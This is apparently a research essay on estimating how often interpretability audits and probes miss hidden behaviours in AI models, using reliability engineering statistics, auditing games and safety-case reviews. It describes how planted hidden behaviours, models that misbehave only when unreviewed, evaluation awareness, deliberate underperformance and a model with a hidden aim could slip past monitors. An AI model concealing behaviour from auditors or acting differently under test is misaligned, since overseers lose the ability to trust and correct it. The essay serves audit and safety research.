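The last probe had too few clean cases for any threshold to meet the limit, so Gao set none. The bound held in the first two settings. In the third, 14 of 75 clean test cases raised an alarm, about twice the rate the bound allowed. If the test cases had come from the same population as the clean cases used to set the threshold, the chance of a result that bad would have been only about 0.2 percent. The bound was calculated correctly, but the test used different tasks from those used to set the threshold.

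A test's bound on a probe's error rate may stop applying as soon as people use the model in a new way. The company that deploys the probe cannot restrict its users to the kinds of messages in the test set, whereas a buyer of metal can reject material that does not meet the specification.

Gao's bound also covers only false alarms. Calculating a lower bound on the detection rate requires real cases, which are scarcer than clean ones. The table's probe for planted instructions caught 20 of 38 cases, or 53 percent. If the cases are independent and future ones are similar, the lower bound on its detection rate is about 38 percent, so the miss rate could be as high as 62 percent.

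## Estimating a miss rate and turning it into a margin

Interpretability has no agreed procedure for estimating how often an audit misses hidden behaviours, so the test programme below is a proposal based on methods from crack inspection, auditing games and probe studies.

### A test programme

Suppose a company wants to release a coding assistant and cite a clean internal audit as evidence that the assistant has no hidden behaviour. The company first has to state what the audit would find, in which model and with how much effort. It might claim that the auditor will report any behaviour that the assistant conceals from users and shows on at least one in ten relevant tasks. The claim should also state how much the auditor can write. Sheshadri and colleagues let their AI auditor write 25,000 tokens before guessing, and a longer audit might have found more.

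Evidence is hard to use when the claim it is meant to support is vague. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), written by six outside reviewers, reports that the safety case did not define severe harm, state whether the system included tools and long-term memory, or argue for how long its conclusion would stay valid. The reviewers had to adopt their own definition of severe harm: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

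Next, the company collects models with known hidden behaviours and checks that each one shows its behaviour, for example with the two criteria that Kane and colleagues registered. It should also include any natural behaviours already found by other means. It has to set aside some cases for developing the tools, because a tool adjusted on the test models will look better on them than on new ones. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models, covering 6 of the 14 behaviours. The same 6 behaviours appear in 12 of the remaining models, so a stricter test would set aside whole behaviours.

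The auditors should not know what the behaviours are or how many of the models have one. Sheshadri and colleagues told their auditor to identify the planted behaviour, so it knew there was something to find. Someone auditing a commercial model doesn't know whether there is anything to find and may give up sooner.

The company adds clean models to measure false alarms. These need harmless extra training of a similar kind and length, or auditors could recognise the planted models by traces of the training alone. The auditor must be free to report nothing, because an auditor required to make ten guesses per model will make ten false reports about each clean one. If the auditor raises no alarm on 59 independent clean models, the false alarm rate is at most 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

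Before the first audit, the company writes down what counts as a correct report, which tools it will try and how it will calculate the result. Suppose it tries five versions of a tool on 20 cases each, and each version detects 60 percent of behaviours in the long run. The best of the five will score a little over 70 percent on average, so publishing only that score would overstate the detection rate.

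The company then calculates a bound, and repeats the programme when the model or the tool changes.

### Measuring false findings with decoys

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) shows how to count false findings when the right answers are unknown. The paper studies patterns in a language model's mistakes, not findings about its internals, but an auditor who checks many possible explanations faces the same risk of picking one that fits by chance.

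In the main test, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 160 questions about codes in a set of linked tables and got 102 right. It got 65 percent of the questions that needed three lookups wrong, compared with 7.5 percent of the questions that needed one, a difference of 57.5 percentage points.

The researchers' procedure, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of the questions, such as "needs three lookups". It uses half the questions to look for patterns and holds back the rest. For each property, it calculates the difference in error rates between questions that have the property and questions that don't. It then makes decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the questions, so any difference a decoy shows is due to chance. The decoys give an estimate of how many findings are false at any threshold:

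estimated false share = (share of decoys that pass × number of real properties) / number of real properties that pass

Suppose 10 of 200 decoys and 6 of 10 real properties pass a threshold. The estimated false share is 0.05 × 10 / 6, or about 8 percent. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10 percent. It confirms a pattern only if the held-back questions show a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction.

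In the main test, JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of them related to long lookups. It confirmed none on samples from two public benchmarks. Repantis and colleagues measured how often it reports patterns that don't exist by shuffling the model's errors and repeating the audit 50,000 times for each set of questions. JANUS confirmed at least one false pattern in 3.3 percent of audits for the main test, and in 2.6 and 8.5 percent for the two benchmarks. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced the highest rate to about 4 percent. A standard statistical correction with the same final check gave rates between 1.4 and 1.6 percent, so the decoys had no advantage over it.

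The researchers also simulated audits with one real pattern to see how often JANUS would confirm it:

| True difference in error rates | Main test | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 10 points | 3.3% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| 15 points | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% |
| Difference needed for about 80% confirmation | 36–37 points | 36–37 points | 46–47 points |

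At least nine times in ten, JANUS would therefore miss a property that made errors 15 points more common. The clean results on the benchmarks are weak evidence that no such property exists. Each audit used only 115 to 160 questions, and larger samples would detect smaller differences. But the final check would still reject many real patterns of less than 10 points, however many questions the auditor used.

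Researchers could similarly use decoys to test feature labels. They could pair each feature with another feature's label, mix these pairs with the real ones, and count how often a judge accepts the wrong label. This would measure the judge's false alarm rate without anyone needing to know what the features really mean, but it would not measure how many real features the method misses.

### From test results to a bound

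An audit's bound uses the same arithmetic as the 29-crack inspection test, with independent planted behaviours in place of cracks:

| Behaviours found | Estimated detection rate | Lower bound, 95% confidence | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 of 29 | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| 45 of 46 | 98% | 90% | 10% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 72% | 28% |

An auditor who finds 16 of 20 behaviours has an estimated miss rate of 20 percent, but the true rate could be twice that. Finding 80 of 100 would make the estimate considerably more precise.

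A test can look larger than it is when several models share the same behaviour. Suppose an auditor found the behaviour in all 56 AuditBench models. If these were 56 independent trials, the result would support a detection rate of at least 95 percent. But the models share only 14 behaviours, and if an auditor who finds a behaviour in one model always finds it in the others that have it, there are only 14 trials and the bound falls to 81 percent. The planning rule for metal batches, with a correlation of 1/2, gives about 22 trials and a bound of 87 percent. Extra models with the same behaviour still help to compare ways of planting it, but the bound improves mainly with new behaviours.

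Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculate cautious bounds for software whose test results may depend on each other. They find that in some scenarios a perfect record gives less confidence than a record with a few failures. This could happen because a long run of successes suggests that results tend to repeat, which would mean each test provides less information than an independent test. They also find that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a claim.

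### What a clean audit is worth

The company in the example wants to know how likely its assistant is to have a hidden behaviour after an audit finds nothing. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

remaining chance = p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

where p is the chance of a hidden behaviour before the audit, m is the miss rate and f is the false alarm rate. Suppose p is 10 percent and f is 5 percent. If the auditor could miss 40 percent of behaviours, as after finding 16 of 20, the remaining chance is

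0.10 × 0.40 / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.045, or 4.5 percent

If the auditor misses at most 10 percent, as after finding 29 of 29, the remaining chance is at most 1.2 percent. The answer also depends heavily on the starting chance, which nobody has measured:

| Chance before the audit | After a clean audit, 10% miss rate | After a clean audit, 40% miss rate | After a clean audit, 78% miss rate |
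|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 4.5% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 30% | 45% |

The last column uses the miss rate from AuditBench's hardest group of models.

The false alarm rate matters much less for interpreting a clean result than for interpreting an alarm. If the chance of a problem before the audit is 10 percent and the miss rate is 40 percent, raising the false alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent increases the chance of a problem after a clean audit from 4.5 to 5.3 percent. The same change lowers the chance that an alarm is correct from 57 to 25 percent.

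These figures combine classical and Bayesian confidence, which have "radically different meanings" according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars. A classical 95 percent bound comes from a method that gives a correct bound in at least 95 percent of repeated tests. A Bayesian 95 percent is a degree of belief about the one system being assessed, and it depends on prior beliefs. Using a classical bound as the miss rate in Bayes' rule gives a cautious estimate, not an exact probability.

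A fully Bayesian calculation would use the expected miss rate instead of the bound. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if someone starts with no opinion about a success rate and then sees n successes in n trials, the expected success rate is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After 29 successes in 29 trials, that is 30/31, so the expected miss rate is 3.2 percent and the remaining chance is about 0.4 percent. A company that used the bound would report a risk three times as high.

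If researchers know the detection rate of an audit of many conversations, they can correct its count of failures. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a framework for measuring how alignment changes as AI systems grow, divides the number of failures found by the detection rate. If an audit with a 60 percent detection rate finds 30 failures, there were probably about 50. If the detection rate is unknown, the uncorrected result gives only an upper limit on how well the system behaves. The correction doesn't help when an audit finds nothing, because zero divided by any detection rate is still zero. If there were three independent failures, an auditor with a 40 percent miss rate would overlook all of them about 6 percent of the time, so a clean result cannot confidently rule out three failures.

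### Whether a yes-or-no finding can have a margin

The formula for the margin of safety can be adapted to an audit. Suppose the company decides that the remaining chance of a hidden behaviour must be no more than 3 percent. With the same 10 percent starting chance and 5 percent false alarm rate, Bayes' rule allows a miss rate of up to 26 percent. A margin could then be

margin = allowed miss rate / highest plausible miss rate − 1

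Finding 29 of 29 gives a margin of 26 / 10 − 1 = +1.6. Finding 16 of 20 gives 26 / 40 − 1 = −0.35, so that audit isn't good enough for the decision, although its estimated miss rate of 20 percent is within the limit. At the same success rate, the company would need about 160 independent cases to show a positive margin. In the nuclear stockpile work by Newcomer and Freeland, a margin that is large compared with its uncertainty also means that a component can change more before it stops meeting its requirement. For the audit that found 29 of 29, the miss rate on natural behaviours could rise from 10 to 26 percent before the company had to change its decision.

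This margin is a suggestion, and it resembles a B-basis strength more than the 1.5 factor. It allows for a limited number of trials, but only on behaviours like those in the test. The 1.5 factor also gives some protection against unexpected loads. It works because engineers can multiply a load, and a bracket that holds 2,700 pounds will normally hold 1,800 pounds in the same direction. Whether a model has a hidden behaviour is a yes-or-no question, so there is no quantity to multiply by 1.5.

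Littlewood and Strigini described the same difficulty for ordinary software in 1993. Engineers can build a structure to withstand more stress than it will undergo if they can identify the stress and the structure responds to it continuously. Software usually fails because of a particular combination of events, not because some quantity is too high. Similarly, an AI model that behaves well under an elaborate attack may still misbehave on an ordinary request that contains a phrase that triggers the failure.

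I suggest at least two possible substitutes for a load factor. The first is a conservative threshold. A yes-or-no alarm often goes off when a score passes a threshold, and researchers can set that threshold lower than the one they would choose from their test data alone. The imaginary deception probe from the previous section had a miss rate of 24 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent at a threshold of 1.28. If natural deception scores half a standard deviation lower than the test examples, the miss rate rises to 41 percent. Lowering the threshold by the same amount, to 0.78, brings the miss rate back to 24 percent but raises the false alarm rate to 22 percent.

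Researchers could set this allowance from past results, as the US Air Force set its 40 percent load limit from past test failures. They would record how far a probe's scores for real cases fell each time they moved it to a new kind of data. The largest fall in 29 independent moves would be a bound like a B-basis value, covering at least 90 percent of similar moves with 95 percent confidence.

A conservative threshold helps only if the natural behaviour leaves a weaker version of the signal the probe detects. If it leaves no such signal, deceptive messages score like honest ones, and lowering the threshold to 0.78 still misses 78 percent of them. The same allowance could be useless for a method that produces no score, such as an auditor's written report.

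The second substitute is to limit what a model may do and widen its permissions as evidence accumulates, just as crews may fly closer to an aircraft's limit load after each stage of testing. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of this approach for self-driving cars that Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping". Each stage of deployment depends on a lower bound on the chance of no failures over a set future period. The bound rises as the cars drive safely, which allows the next stage.

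Another formula from Littlewood and Strigini shows how slowly such permissions would widen for somebody who relied only on the record. If a system has run for a time T without failing, and the observer has no other information about it,

chance of no failure during a further time t = T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 111 hours without one is 1,000 / 1,111, or 90 percent. If the company requires at least a 90 percent chance for each stage, each stage can be at most a ninth as long as all the earlier experience. Reaching 10,000 hours would take 22 stages, and the chance of getting there without a failure would be 10 percent. The company therefore has to limit the damage each failure can do, for example by requiring human approval for anything the assistant cannot undo.

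Widening permissions in stages gives weaker evidence of safety for a model than for an aircraft. Engineers can compare predicted and measured loads at 80 percent of the limit and learn something about 100 percent. A model with a hidden aim might behave perfectly until it has permissions that make misbehaviour worthwhile, so its record under tight limits could be a poor guide to its behaviour under looser ones. The monitors also need their own measured miss rate, because a record with no detected failures may include some they missed.

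### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Engineers have found testing inadequate for proving that software almost never fails. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a computer system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which amounts to about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take about 114 years to produce one expected failure. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from the formula above. Without other evidence, an observer must see a billion hours of operation without failure to have an even chance of another billion without failure.

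When software testers fix faults as they find them, the rare faults remain, because the common ones appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A hidden behaviour with a very rare trigger would be similarly hard to find by watching an AI model work.

The number of audit cases grows just as quickly. An auditor has to find 299 independent behaviours without a miss to show a miss rate below 1 percent, and 2,995 to show one below 0.1 percent. Bringing a 10 percent starting chance down to one in a million, with the same false alarm rate, would take about 350,000 without a miss.

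Adding a second audit method helps less than it would if the two methods' misses were independent. Two independent methods that each miss 40 percent of hidden behaviours would together miss 16 percent. But in experiments, separately written versions of the same program tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose half of all hidden behaviours are easy to find and each method misses 10 percent of them, while the other half are hard and each method misses 70 percent. Each method still misses 40 percent overall, but if their misses are independent within each half, together they miss (0.01 + 0.49) / 2, or 25 percent.

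These arguments rule out very strong claims more than modest ones. Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month could reach the one-in-a-billion standard after about 16 days of testing. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that they had set a fixed numerical limit, since what testers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. They noted that faster computers had made much longer tests possible, which shifts doubt to the reliability of the test equipment and the judge of correct answers. An audit programme that uses an AI judge has the same weakness. If the judge wrongly accepts 1 percent of incorrect reports, those mistakes could hide the misses that a very large test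 is meant to count.

Aviation has not solved this problem either. In Littlewood and Strigini's paraphrase of DO-178B, the standard for aircraft software, the software must have a very low probability of failure, nobody can prove in practice that it does, and it is certified by some other, insufficient method. They admit that some people called their paraphrase a caricature.

### Models that change or notice the test

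Littlewood and Strigini distinguish two errors in forecasting how a new product will behave from data on old ones. The sample may not represent the old products well, and the new product may be too different from them for the comparison to hold. More testing of old products reduces only the first error. In 1993 there was no convincing measure of how similar two programs were. AI developers would need such a measure to decide when an old audit result still applies to a new model.

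A cautious company would repeat the whole programme for a new base model or training method, and use a smaller set of new cases after minor training, much as the FAA distinguishes new, similar and derivative structures. But the FAA can compare stresses and materials, whereas a small amount of training can plant a hidden behaviour in a model without changing much else. Statistical methods for self-driving cars can carry evidence over from one version to the next, but some assume that the change improved the system. A developer can't safely assume that a change made a model less able to hide things. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case point out that developers deliberately build abilities such as a model's awareness of its own situation, because these make products more useful.

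Audits could also miss more as models become less aligned. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* shows by calculation that if the detection rate falls as systems grow, the audited result can stay flat while true alignment falls towards zero. Only measuring the detection rate again would reveal this.

Unlike metal, a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Anthropic's judge flagged 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts for evaluation awareness. If planted behaviours appear even when the model suspects a test, but a natural one does not, the miss rate measured on the planted ones will be too low. Researchers could include models trained to behave well when they suspect a test, as Kane and colleagues did with models that misbehaved only when nobody seemed likely to review their work. That would measure one kind of concealment, but there might be others.

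### Safety cases with numbers

Some researchers have tried to put probabilities on a whole safety case, in which an audit would be one piece of evidence among several. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied part of an argument that an AI system could not help people carry out cyberattacks. The conclusion of that part depended on all seven of its components. To be 95 percent confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3 percent confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With only 95 percent confidence in each component, and assuming the components are independent, confidence in the conclusion would be about 70 percent.

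Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3 percent to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, and a complete safety case has many more components. They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help, although shared blind spots would reduce the benefit, as in the earlier example of two audit methods. They also propose having language models estimate the probabilities instead of human experts, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily right.

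The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case declined to give numbers because they considered the probabilities too subjective and several pieces of evidence overlapped. They graded the evidence in words instead, judging that the tests gave "moderate" support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show top human-level stealth on those tests, and only "weak" support for the claim that it lacked such ability in real use. They mainly doubted whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over, and more precise arithmetic would not settle either question. They also found no proof that the model had not deliberately done badly.

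Later work shows that part of a safety case can be quantified before the whole case can. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case for a company called RobotCorp, which replaces Google DeepMind's undefined "severe harm" with a numerical threshold. The case is still too immature for a numerical estimate of confidence in its conclusion.

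Other critics think AI safety cases rely too much on developers finding nothing wrong when a system is ready for release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue this in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which compares AI safety cases with established practice in fields such as aerospace. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and tests are only one part of the argument for their safety. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases more generally and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk, from the start of development until the system is retired.
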